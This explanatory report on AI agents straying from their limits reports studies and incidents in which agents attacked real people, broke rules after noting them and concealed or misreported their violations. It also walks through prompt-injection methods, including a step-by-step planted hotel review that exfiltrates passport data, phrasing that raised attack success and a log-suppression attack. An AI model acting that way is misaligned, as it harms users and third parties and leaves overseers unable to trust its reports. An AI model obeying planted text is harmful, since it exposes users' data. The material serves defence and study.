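People who set a task sometimes leave its limits unstated. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists as one cause that nobody had told the agents not to use their internet access this way. AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably without being told. According to OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover what they could do on the rest of the internet.

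Stating a limit helps. In the small-business experiment described earlier, the agent strayed far less often when its purpose was clear. But hundreds of agents disregarded the ExploitGym instructions, which were also explicit. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that where the limit appears also matters a great deal.

Lee and colleagues built 97 scenarios in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a hospital system and a university. In each, an employee gives an agent a routine task and leaves, and the agent cannot fully complete the task without breaking a rule. For example, a research grant payment needs two signatures but has only one. Each task has a version in which the employee states the rule in the instructions, and another in which the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. They ran 12 open models, which anyone can download,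 and used code rather than a model's judgment to check whether the agent had broken the rule.

Without added pressure to finish, the agents broke 4.7 per cent of the rules the employee stated and 32.2 per cent of the rules in documents. All 12 models broke document rules at a higher rate. In the runs with added pressure, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the agent had seen the rule. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it.

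This is a problem for the owner of a data service, whose terms and refusals reach the agent only as text it reads during the task. If commercial agents behave like these models, the owner's rules carry less weight with an agent than its instructions do. This may be partly a side effect of making models resist prompt injection, though Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The 12 models behind the 32.2 per cent average also fall into two groups. Six broke between 50 and 66 per cent of the document rules, and the other six between 0.5 and 6.2 per cent. Both groups faced the same tasks in the same software, so the difference must come from the models. Some developers have evidently made their models follow rules in documents, whether or not they meant to.

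### Limits lost from a long context

An instruction near the top of an agent's context, its running text, might lose influence as the context grows. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most later work on goal drift starts from.

Four models each managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions to pursue a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies held. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed for a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering the model to change course. The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal when there is no pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. A model that puts 80 per cent into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score runs from 0, for no drift, to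 1.

When the goal was profit and the instructions only stated it, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the model to pursue only the stated goal significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

A harder version told the model to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the four, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but it was sometimes slow to sell the ones it already held. Some of those runs were more than 90,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

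To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they instead filled that phase with nonsense replies in the model's own voice, the drift grew with the number of replies, which suggests that a model copies the pattern of its earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this finding were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. If the finding holds for research agents, an agent that has already worked around three failed requests is more likely to work around a fourth, because its context is full of examples of doing so.

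The test used 2024 models in a game with two opposed goals and constant pressure, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift*, the 2026 follow-up, credits Arike for the original code.

Limits can also drop out of an agent's context. The software that runs an agent often condenses a long history into a summary, and in tests mentioned earlier, some agents began to break their constraints only after this had happened. This summarizing may also have widened the gap that Lee and colleagues measured. Their software always kept the employee's first message whole, so a rule in that message survived, while a rule from a document might not. But summarizing can't explain much of the gap, since most of the agents in the sample had written the rule down before they broke it. It explains even less of what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents discussed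 the restriction at length.

### Tasks that permitted means cannot finish

Most of the serious cases involve impossible tasks. At Hugging Face, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within its limits. AISI found that this did not fully explain the behavior, because some agents went beyond their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

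Lee and colleagues built scenarios in which the agent always had to either leave the task unfinished or break a rule. To measure the effect of more pressure to finish, they ran every task again with the software's standard instructions to keep working until done, an extra sentence telling the agent to see the task through, and up to six automatic reminders that sent it back to work if it stopped early. The violation rate rose from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent for document rules and from 4.7 to 8.5 per cent for rules stated by the employee.

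Half of the extra violations came before the agent had received any reminder. Ordinary instructions like "don't stop until it's done", which developers routinely give agents, were enough to cause them. In the sample, agents mistook a reminder for permission in only four of 91 violations. They most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

The most common way of breaking a rule, in 52 of 178 sampled violations, was to use an emergency option meant for other situations after the normal route was blocked. In the grant payment example, the agent first tried to sign as an authorised person. The payment tool rejected this, and the agent stopped and reported that a signature was missing. After the second reminder, it noted that the emergency route was for payments the bank had returned, then used it anyway. When the employee had stated the rule, the same model did not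 break it, even after all six reminders.

Performance targets have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents on tasks where a target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. The tasks either demand the result or attach incentives to it. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent, and most models were at 25 per cent or above. Some models later judged their own actions unethical, much as the agents at Hugging Face did while they were still attacking.

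Tasks that rely on public statistics are often impossible because many reasonable questions have no published answer. The question behind the Medicare intrusion may have been one of these. An operator can tell the agent that "not published" is an acceptable answer. None of these experiments measured how much that would help, though it is easy to try.

### What AISI counted

AISI's incident came from 122 runs of hacking tests, in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI found 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found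 no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm, and it is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The rate varies a lot by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs between them, but if each run is an independent trial, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

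In a second test, published in September and run entirely in simulation, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on.

OpenAI, however, says its evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since AISI measured one kind of violation in a hacking exercise and OpenAI combined many kinds. An operator whose agent looks up statistics should probably give more weight to OpenAI's broader measure, though OpenAI was assessing its own product.

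OpenAI did not consider the problem solved. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges failures that remain and limits in the company's monitoring.

### Small risks over many steps

A long task gives an agent many opportunities to leave its scope. If the probability of leaving at each step is *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability of leaving at least once in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 0.1 per cent per step, the probability over 200 steps is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18 per cent. The per-step probabilities in the table are invented.

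| Chance per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |

For the risk over 200 steps to be as low as 1 per cent, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 20,000. An operator would have to watch tens of thousands of steps to confirm a rate that low.

The calculation is a useful warning, but real steps are not independent. For one thing, the risk is concentrated at certain moments. If an agent never leaves its scope on 199 ordinary steps but does so 18 per cent of the time on the one step where a service refuses it, the total risk is the same 18 per cent. Cutting the task to 100 steps would not reduce that risk if the refusal was still among them, but stopping at the refusal would remove it entirely.

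One departure also tends to lead to another. AISI counted 19 actions in 122 runs. If they had occurred at random, they would have touched about 18 runs, but they touched only 10. Differences between models explain only part of this, because the 17 actions by Mythos 5 were also clustered. They touched nine of its 43 runs, compared with about 14 if they had occurred at random. AISI describes most of the actions as one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

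When departures cluster, a formula that assumes they are independent overstates how many tasks go wrong and understates how badly. In 1,000 tasks of 200 steps, a rate of 0.1 per cent per step produces about 200 departures. If they were independent, they would affect about 181 tasks. If they came in groups of ten, they would affect only 20 tasks, or 2 per cent, and each would be a serious incident.

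Separate runs can also influence each other. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. At Hugging Face, the share of message-board agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after a single agent confirmed a way in. An operator who runs many agents at once could see no departures from the task for weeks and then hundreds in a day.

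### From test rates to products

AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests, and that there is no clear indication that it happens there. The tests did not resemble ordinary use, because the task was to attack something, the agents had open access to the internet, and the filters were off. The 21 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a commercial agent will impersonate people on its own initiative.

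The figures are not just a product of missing safeguards. A cyber classifier is meant to detect hacking, and many departures involve none. The models that Lee and colleagues tested ran on default settings and broke rules with everyday office commands, such as releasing a payment, which a cyber classifier would not be expected to block. The study used only one agent program and no commercial closed models, so its percentages may not carry over to the products most people use.

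Tests can also underestimate how often agents break rules, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Agents' own reports are unreliable too. In the sampled violations, the six models that broke the most rules admitted it in at most nine of about 20 runs each, and several claimed to have complied.

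For products in use, individual cases have been reported, but there are no rates. Mint reports that METR's database held as many as 44 incidents by May 2026 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intent, but nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. The same article describes how Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had set a permission to "Always" and assumed that Muse would still ask him about each offer. Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls. This is barely drift by the definition used here, because the user had allowed the action without realising it.

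The comparisons within an experiment are probably more reliable than the percentages. With the same models and software, results changed measurably depending on whether the user or a document stated the rule, and on whether the instructions emphasized completing the task. An operator can measure its own agent by varying the same two factors on a copy of the service. The test has to include questions the service cannot answer, because an agent that always finds the answer never has to decide what to do after a refusal.

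## How text in a web page or record takes over an agent

An attacker can inject a prompt by posting a review, opening a support ticket or editing a page that an agent will later read, without breaking into any system. If the attack works, the agent uses its own valid access to follow the instructions in that text. In tests, success rates have ranged from almost zero to more than 80 per cent, depending on the model, the software around it, where the text appears and how many tries the attacker gets.

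### One stream of text

The agent's software puts a hotel review into the same text as the traveller's request. It adds markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including the markers, and the extra weight is only a tendency learned from examples. Nothing in the format forces the model to treat the review purely as information.

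Agents need to follow some of the instructions they find on web pages. A ministry's page may explain that figures from before 2015 are in a separate archive, and a hotel may ask guests who arrive after ten to phone ahead. The model therefore has to judge whether a sentence explains how to do the task or is meant to change it, and attackers write text to make it judge wrongly.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

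It is dangerous to expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Security engineers may expect one because both attacks pass data off as a command, and web developers know how to prevent SQL injection.

The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. Suppose a hotel site lets visitors search by city. The site sends the database a command with a blank for the city and supplies the visitor's text separately, instead of pasting the text into the command. The database interprets the command before it receives the text, so it only compares the text with its list of cities. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the search finds no matching city and returns no results.

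This works because the command is complete before the data arrives, and because the database can use the data without interpreting it. Neither is true of an agent. Its next action is supposed to depend on what it has just read, and the same process interprets a review and picks the action. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark which parts are data, but he regards these as attempts to overlay a distinction the technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that builders should aim to make it rarer and less damaging.

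The argument is convincing that a model can't guarantee resistance to injection, but it doesn't settle how often attacks must succeed. A human clerk also receives instructions and data through the same channel, and usually knows not to obey a note in a customer's file. A model could in principle become as hard to fool as a good clerk, or harder. It still wouldn't offer the guarantee of a parameterised query, which works equally reliably however many times an attacker tries.

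### Where the text gets in

Any text that reaches the model is a possible entry point for prompt injection, including text the operator doesn't think of as content. The table lists the main entry points for agents that work on live data.

| Entry point | Who can write there | How the agent comes to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The owner, advertisers, anyone who can edit the page | A search leads the agent to it |
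| Review or comment | Usually anyone with an account | The agent compares hotels or products |
| Support ticket | Any customer | An employee asks an agent to go through new tickets |
| Free-text field in a database | Whoever filled in the form | A query returns the field along with the figures |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes the tool | The software loads it when it connects the tool |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier | The software adds it to a later task |

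Free-text fields matter most to the owner of a public data service. A database of consumer complaints or product faults may contain thousands of remarks written by the public, and even a query for a total can return some of them. If an attacker wrote one of those remarks, the service passes it on to every agent whose query returns it, even if the server is working correctly.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. Many agents connect to outside tools through MCP servers, which are programs that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol, or load "skills", which are packages of written instructions for a kind of task. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. It found prompt injection or a poisoned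 tool description in 22 per cent of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious and 26 per cent of the flagged skills. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't measure how common bad servers are, but they show that some attackers now prefer written instructions to malicious code.

When an agent has stored memory, an attack can take effect long after the agent reads the planted text. For example, an agent could read a planted sentence in March, save it as a fact about the user, and act on it in April during a task that involves no suspicious page. Someone who examines only the April task won't find anything suspicious. So far, mostly researchers have demonstrated these attacks, and attackers don't yet use them widely, according to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*.

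The same model can resist injected instructions in one channel and follow them in another. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark, tested injections through several channels. Those in group chats worked on every model. Those in emails worked between 2 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Those on a text-sharing site worked 20 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro but never against four other models. *LivePI* attributes the group-chat result at least partly to how the agent handles chat content. An operator may be able to fix that kind of weakness without changing the model.

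### One planted review, step by step

In this invented case, a traveller asks a booking agent for a room under 200 a night. The agent can search a booking site, message hotels and pay, and it has the traveller's phone and passport numbers on file.

1. Someone with an account on the booking site posts a review of a real hotel. It begins with a few sentences about breakfast. The rest imitates a notice from the site to automated assistants about how guests must confirm their identity, and includes a contact address that belongs to the attacker.
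2. A week later the agent searches for rooms. The site returns nine hotels, and the model requests the reviews of the three cheapest, which include this one. The software adds all the reviews to the model's text.
3. The model chooses its next step. Hotels do sometimes ask for identity details, so the notice looks like part of an ordinary booking. This time, the model treats it as one.
4. The model requests a message to the contact address, containing the traveller's phone number and passport number. The software checks whether the agent may send messages. It may, so the message goes out.
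5. The model returns to the original task, books the hotel at 180 a night, and reports the name, dates and price.

The traveller gets the room they asked for and a summary that is accurate but leaves out one message. The room is within budget, so a spending cap would not have helped. The message is in the log, which the traveller has no particular reason to open.

The review could instead have changed the booking. If the notice claimed that the other two hotels had closed, the agent might have booked this one at 195 when a better room was available at 150. The agent would then have taken only the kinds of action the traveller allowed, and the money would have gone to a genuine hotel. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, a listing that gets a model to recommend its hotel every time, to show the limits of defences that isolate the model from its tools.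 A fake review could have the same effect without containing any instruction, for instance by claiming that the hotel next door has bedbugs. Such a lie is not prompt injection, and it fools human readers too.

The attacker in this example did not know the traveller, the model or the operator, and only had to guess that agents read reviews and that some can send messages. Debenedetti and colleagues found that adding the correct names of the user and the model to the planted text raised its success rate only from 45.8 to 47.7 per cent, while a wrong name for either cut it to about 23 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know whose agent will read a review therefore does better to leave names out.

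### AgentDojo and the first travel-booking tests

AgentDojo is a simulated environment from 2024 in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while some of the data they read contains planted text. Its 97 tasks cover office work, messaging, banking and travel. Debenedetti and colleagues paired them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one travel example, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and the attacker wants a reservation at the most expensive hotel in Paris. Code then checks the state of the simulated systems to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met.

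In the main test, where the agents had no special defences, the planted text succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases against GPT-4o, 33.9 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11.3 per cent against Claude 3 Opus and 1.0 per cent against Command R+. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, under 25 per cent for the best agents, which doesn't match these results. The low rate for Command R+ is weak evidence of safety, because the model completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks and was often not capable enough to do what the attacker wanted either.

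The attacker's phrasing had a large effect. Three blunt versions, such as a simple order to ignore earlier instructions, each worked less than 6 per cent of the time against GPT-4o. The version that produced the 47.7 per cent result presented the same goal as an important message from the user. Text also worked better at the end of a tool result than near the beginning. Neither phrasing nor position would make a difference to a parameterised query, and both findings support David C's account of a model that only weighs tokens.

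Attack success rates in the travel tests depend heavily on how success is defined. The most demanding goal was to make the agent book the expensive Paris hotel and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. No attack on GPT-4o achieved both, but the agent often did one of the two, which the traveller would probably still consider a successful attack.

These models are now old, and the attacks were not tailored to any particular model. AgentDojo is useful mainly as a design that later tests have copied or extended.

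### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attacks placed in content that the agent read succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent when participants tried to persuade the agent directly. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent.

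These percentages are per session, and a participant could make many attempts in one session. For all attacks together, the success rate was 12.7 per cent per session but only about 3.4 per cent per attempt. Comparing results from different tests therefore requires knowing what each test counts.

Gray Swan then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules after a single attack in 20 to 60 per cent of the settings, and most models did so within ten attacks in nearly all settings. Every attack had already worked on some model, so these rates apply to an attacker with a good collection rather than a beginner.

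The company ran a second competition that dealt only with indirect injection and required the agent to hide what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The planted text was in places that outsiders might control, such as review fields, advertisements on booking pages and comments in code. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often on agents that called tools, at 4.8 per cent on average, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents that operated a screen and 2.5 per cent for coding agents.

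An attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer to the user also showed no sign of it, so agents carried out the harmful action more often than these rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the 8.5 per cent success rate. By the same calculation, Opus 4.5 carried out the attacker's action in about 2 per cent of attempts. Concealment still matters, because users normally see only the final answer.

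Attacks that beat strong models tended to work on weak ones too. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who finds such a template does not need to know which model will read it. Greater ability alone gave little protection, since attacks succeeded at very different rates against models with similar scores on a hard science test.

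Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they needed to trigger, information a real attacker usually lacks. That advantage doesn't make the rates an upper bound, because attackers can be much more skilled than the participants were. When OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of this competition, it beat GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the settings, compared with 13 per cent for the human participants.

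A large number of successful attacks can also give a false impression of variety. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but 63 successful attacks were near copies of the simulation template. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set may be one attack repeated many times.

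### One attempt and many

Some developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in the system cards that describe a model's tests at release. The more useful cards give the rate after several attempts as well as after one. For Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100, on a set of strong attacks from Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the figures that Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July.

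| Model and test | After one attempt | After many attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
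| Muse Spark, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | Not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | Not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |

Only the last four rows come from the same test, so the fall from 4.7 to 0.2 per cent between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 may be partly due to easier attacks. Within that test, attackers given 15 attempts were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, although both were leading models released in the same summer.

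Repeated injection attempts succeed less often than they would if each had the same independent chance. At 4.7 per cent per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99 per cent of the time, but the measured figure for Opus 4.5 was 63 per cent. Some settings seem to resist nearly every attempt while others fail after only a few, and an operator cannot tell from the average rate which kind their agent is in.

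The relevant column depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one company's data can keep sending emails to its agent, so the rate after many attempts applies. Someone who plants a hotel review makes one attempt on each agent that reads it, so the single-attempt rate applies. If 10,000 agents with a rate of 0.2 per cent read the review, about 20 will follow its instructions.

The same model's resistance to injection can also vary widely with the setting, so a rate measured in coding is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads hotel pages. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, where it had no safeguards, but gave way on 17.8 per cent of first attempts when it operated a screen. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03 per cent per attempt in coding against an automated attacker that adapts to its target, and a headline figure of 31 per cent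 for a browser agent before safeguards engaged. The coding figure probably rose from zero because the test was harder, since the newer model is unlikely to be so much weaker.

Anthropic says that prompt injection was where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios when the protections in Anthropic's own software were in place. This is a large improvement if the tests were as hard as before. However, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and the figures come from the company that sells the model.

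In OpenAI's own tests, 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with only about 0.05 per cent of direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol on indirect attacks, but Anthropic's comparison found Sol the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models. The two companies used different attacks and environments, which makes the results harder to interpret, and differences this small between versions probably should not decide which one to use.

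The test closest to the booking agent gave some of the worst results. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes 130 travel tasks, 30 of them hotel searches and bookings, and lets attackers plant text in the environment, in tools and in skills. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro completed 99.2 per cent of the tasks when nobody interfered, but did what the attacker wanted in 84.2 per cent of the tests with planted text. GPT-5.4 did so in 55.0 per cent. When the user openly asked for the harmful action, the rates were 52.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. Developers have trained these models to refuse some harmful requests from users, and planted text apparently gets around part of that training.

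These figures and the 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 can both be right, because the tests differ in the model, the agent software, the strength of the attack and the range of places where the attacker could write. Any of these can change the rate several times over, so an operator who wants to know the rate for a particular booking agent will have to test that agent.

### Demonstrations and attacks on real products

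Researchers have shown many times that injection works on products people use. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated it with Supabase, a widely used database service, and Cursor, a programming assistant. The company set up a support desk with invented data, so nobody lost any real data. A "customer" opened a ticket containing text addressed to the assistant, and a developer later asked the assistant to show the latest tickets. The assistant read the planted text, queried a table of secret access tokens, and copied them into the ticket, where the customer could read them. The assistant could read the whole database through the developer's connection. Injection can do serious damage when an agent has such broad access, reads untrusted text and can send data out.

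EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in 2025, showed that text hidden in an email could also influence an assistant that reads the user's mail (Clubic, *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, October 2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one attack used poisoned memory.

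Malicious attacks are much harder to document. The most detailed account from 2026 is in the Clubic report, where Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, describes a firm that used agents to search its security logs for signs of intrusion. The logs included free-text fields from each web request, and the attackers used one of these fields to tell the agent to stop recording traffic from their address for a short time. The agent obeyed, and the attackers later sent a message telling it to return to normal. Nobody noticed the attack while it was happening.

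Merveille doesn't name the firm, nobody has independently confirmed the story, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. The method is still plausible, since it needs only a free-text field and an agent that reads it. The case also suggests why so few attacks have been confirmed, because a successful injection can remove its own traces, or at least leave the user with an answer that looks normal. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for injecting agents by August 2026, so the number of public cases may grow.

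By contrast, Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes an email agent running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of it. Its instructions included a short list of things never to do at an email's request. Willison thinks the training developers give their models has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution is warranted because, even if all the attempts were independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,000, and a more skilled attacker than those who took part could do better.

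## Finding and closing what a public data service exposes

The owner of a statistics portal, a catalogue or a booking site controls which machines answer requests from the internet and how much damage a bad request can do, but can't retrain the agents that visit or see their instructions. An attempted attack on the US Department of Education's site got nothing, while the agent at the Medicare portal ran commands on the server. Most of the remedies are ordinary web security measures that predate AI agents, but owners of public data have had little reason to hurry with them until now.

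### Why services with nothing secret are exposed

A typical portal has a form in which anyone can pick, say, a medicine and a year. The form sends these choices to reporting software, which builds a query, runs it and shows the result as a table. Developers of older portals often relied on the form's drop-down lists to allow only valid choices. But a program can bypass the form and send the server any text in place of the year, which leaves badly written reporting software open to code injection. The Medicare flaw was in an interface of this kind.

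Program files, settings, logs and old backups often sit on the same server as the reporting software. The settings may include the software's database password. A visitor who gets past the form can read material the owner never thought of as part of the website.

Test copies of a site are another way in. Engineers make a copy to try out a change, switch off some protections to make testing easier, and leave the copy running when they move on. People can often find the copy even if the main site doesn't link to it, because public registers of security certificates list the names of many such sites.

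An interactive map or chart runs in the visitor's browser, so every visitor receives any login it uses to fetch data. The login in the New South Wales crime map also gave access to far more than a map presumably needs.

Owners leave these weaknesses in place largely because the data is public, and security teams with limited time protect payment records first. Services Australia initially rated the Medicare incident "low" in impact, Information Age reports, which fairly described the data involved. New funding doesn't quickly change these priorities. The government had set aside $160 million for the agency's cybersecurity in May 2026, a month before the intrusion, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026).

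Many of these services are also old. In 2025, 59 per cent of Australian government entities said legacy technology was affecting their ability to apply key security controls, according to Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT*. Legacy technology means systems that their makers no longer support or that cannot meet current security requirements. The British government estimates that about 28 per cent of its central systems use such technology. The first figure is a share of organisations and the second is a share of systems, so they can't be compared directly.

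A "low" rating based on the data can also leave out the other systems the server can reach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers can chain several minor flaws into a serious breach. For example, an attacker could break into a statistics server and use it to reach a payments system on the same network.

### When another attempt costs nothing

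The low value of their data used to partly protect public portals, since few criminals would spend a week breaking into one for figures it gives away. But an agent told to find one of those figures has reason to keep trying, and each attempt costs its operator almost nothing. Information Age's article on legacy systems makes a similar point, that AI does not create the flaws in ageing systems but may change how quickly and persistently they are found and exploited.

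Suppose, for illustration, that a portal has 40 forms with ten fields each, and a tester tries 20 odd values in every field. That takes 8,000 requests. A person sending one a minute would need more than three working weeks. The agents would need about an hour at the average rate they sent requests to the Department of Education, a little over two a second.

Officials warned in 2026 that attackers could exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery. *Frontier AI*, a notice from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, describes a fall "from days to hours", and the Australian Cyber Security Centre also writes of exploits within hours. Tony Burke, Australia's Home Affairs Minister, said the time had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Australian Signals Directorate's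 *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a joint warning from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, came out on 22 June, three days after the Medicare intrusion and long before the Australian government knew about the intrusion.

The agencies' notices give no measurements, and Burke gives no source for his figures. His figures probably fit widely used products best, where time is measured from when somebody announces a flaw and the maker issues a patch. The Medicare flaw seems to have been in the portal's own code, since Services Australia formed a team to fix "coding vulnerabilities" there. Nobody announces a flaw in one agency's own code, and the agent apparently found and used this one within a single visit. Faster patching would not have helped, and the portal's owner could only have prevented the break-in by finding the flaw first.

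A quick response still limits the damage once an owner hears of a flaw. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and began checking it after the weekend. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, about 135 hours after the email arrived and 88 days after the break-in.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that boards accept brief outages of internet-facing services so that repairs can be made quickly. This advice is easy to follow for a portal of annual statistics, because most researchers can wait a day. The low rating that made the incident seem less urgent was also a good reason to switch the portal off first and investigate afterwards. A booking site loses money every hour it is down, so its owner needs a way to shut off one feature without closing the rest.

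### A block on bots is not an access control

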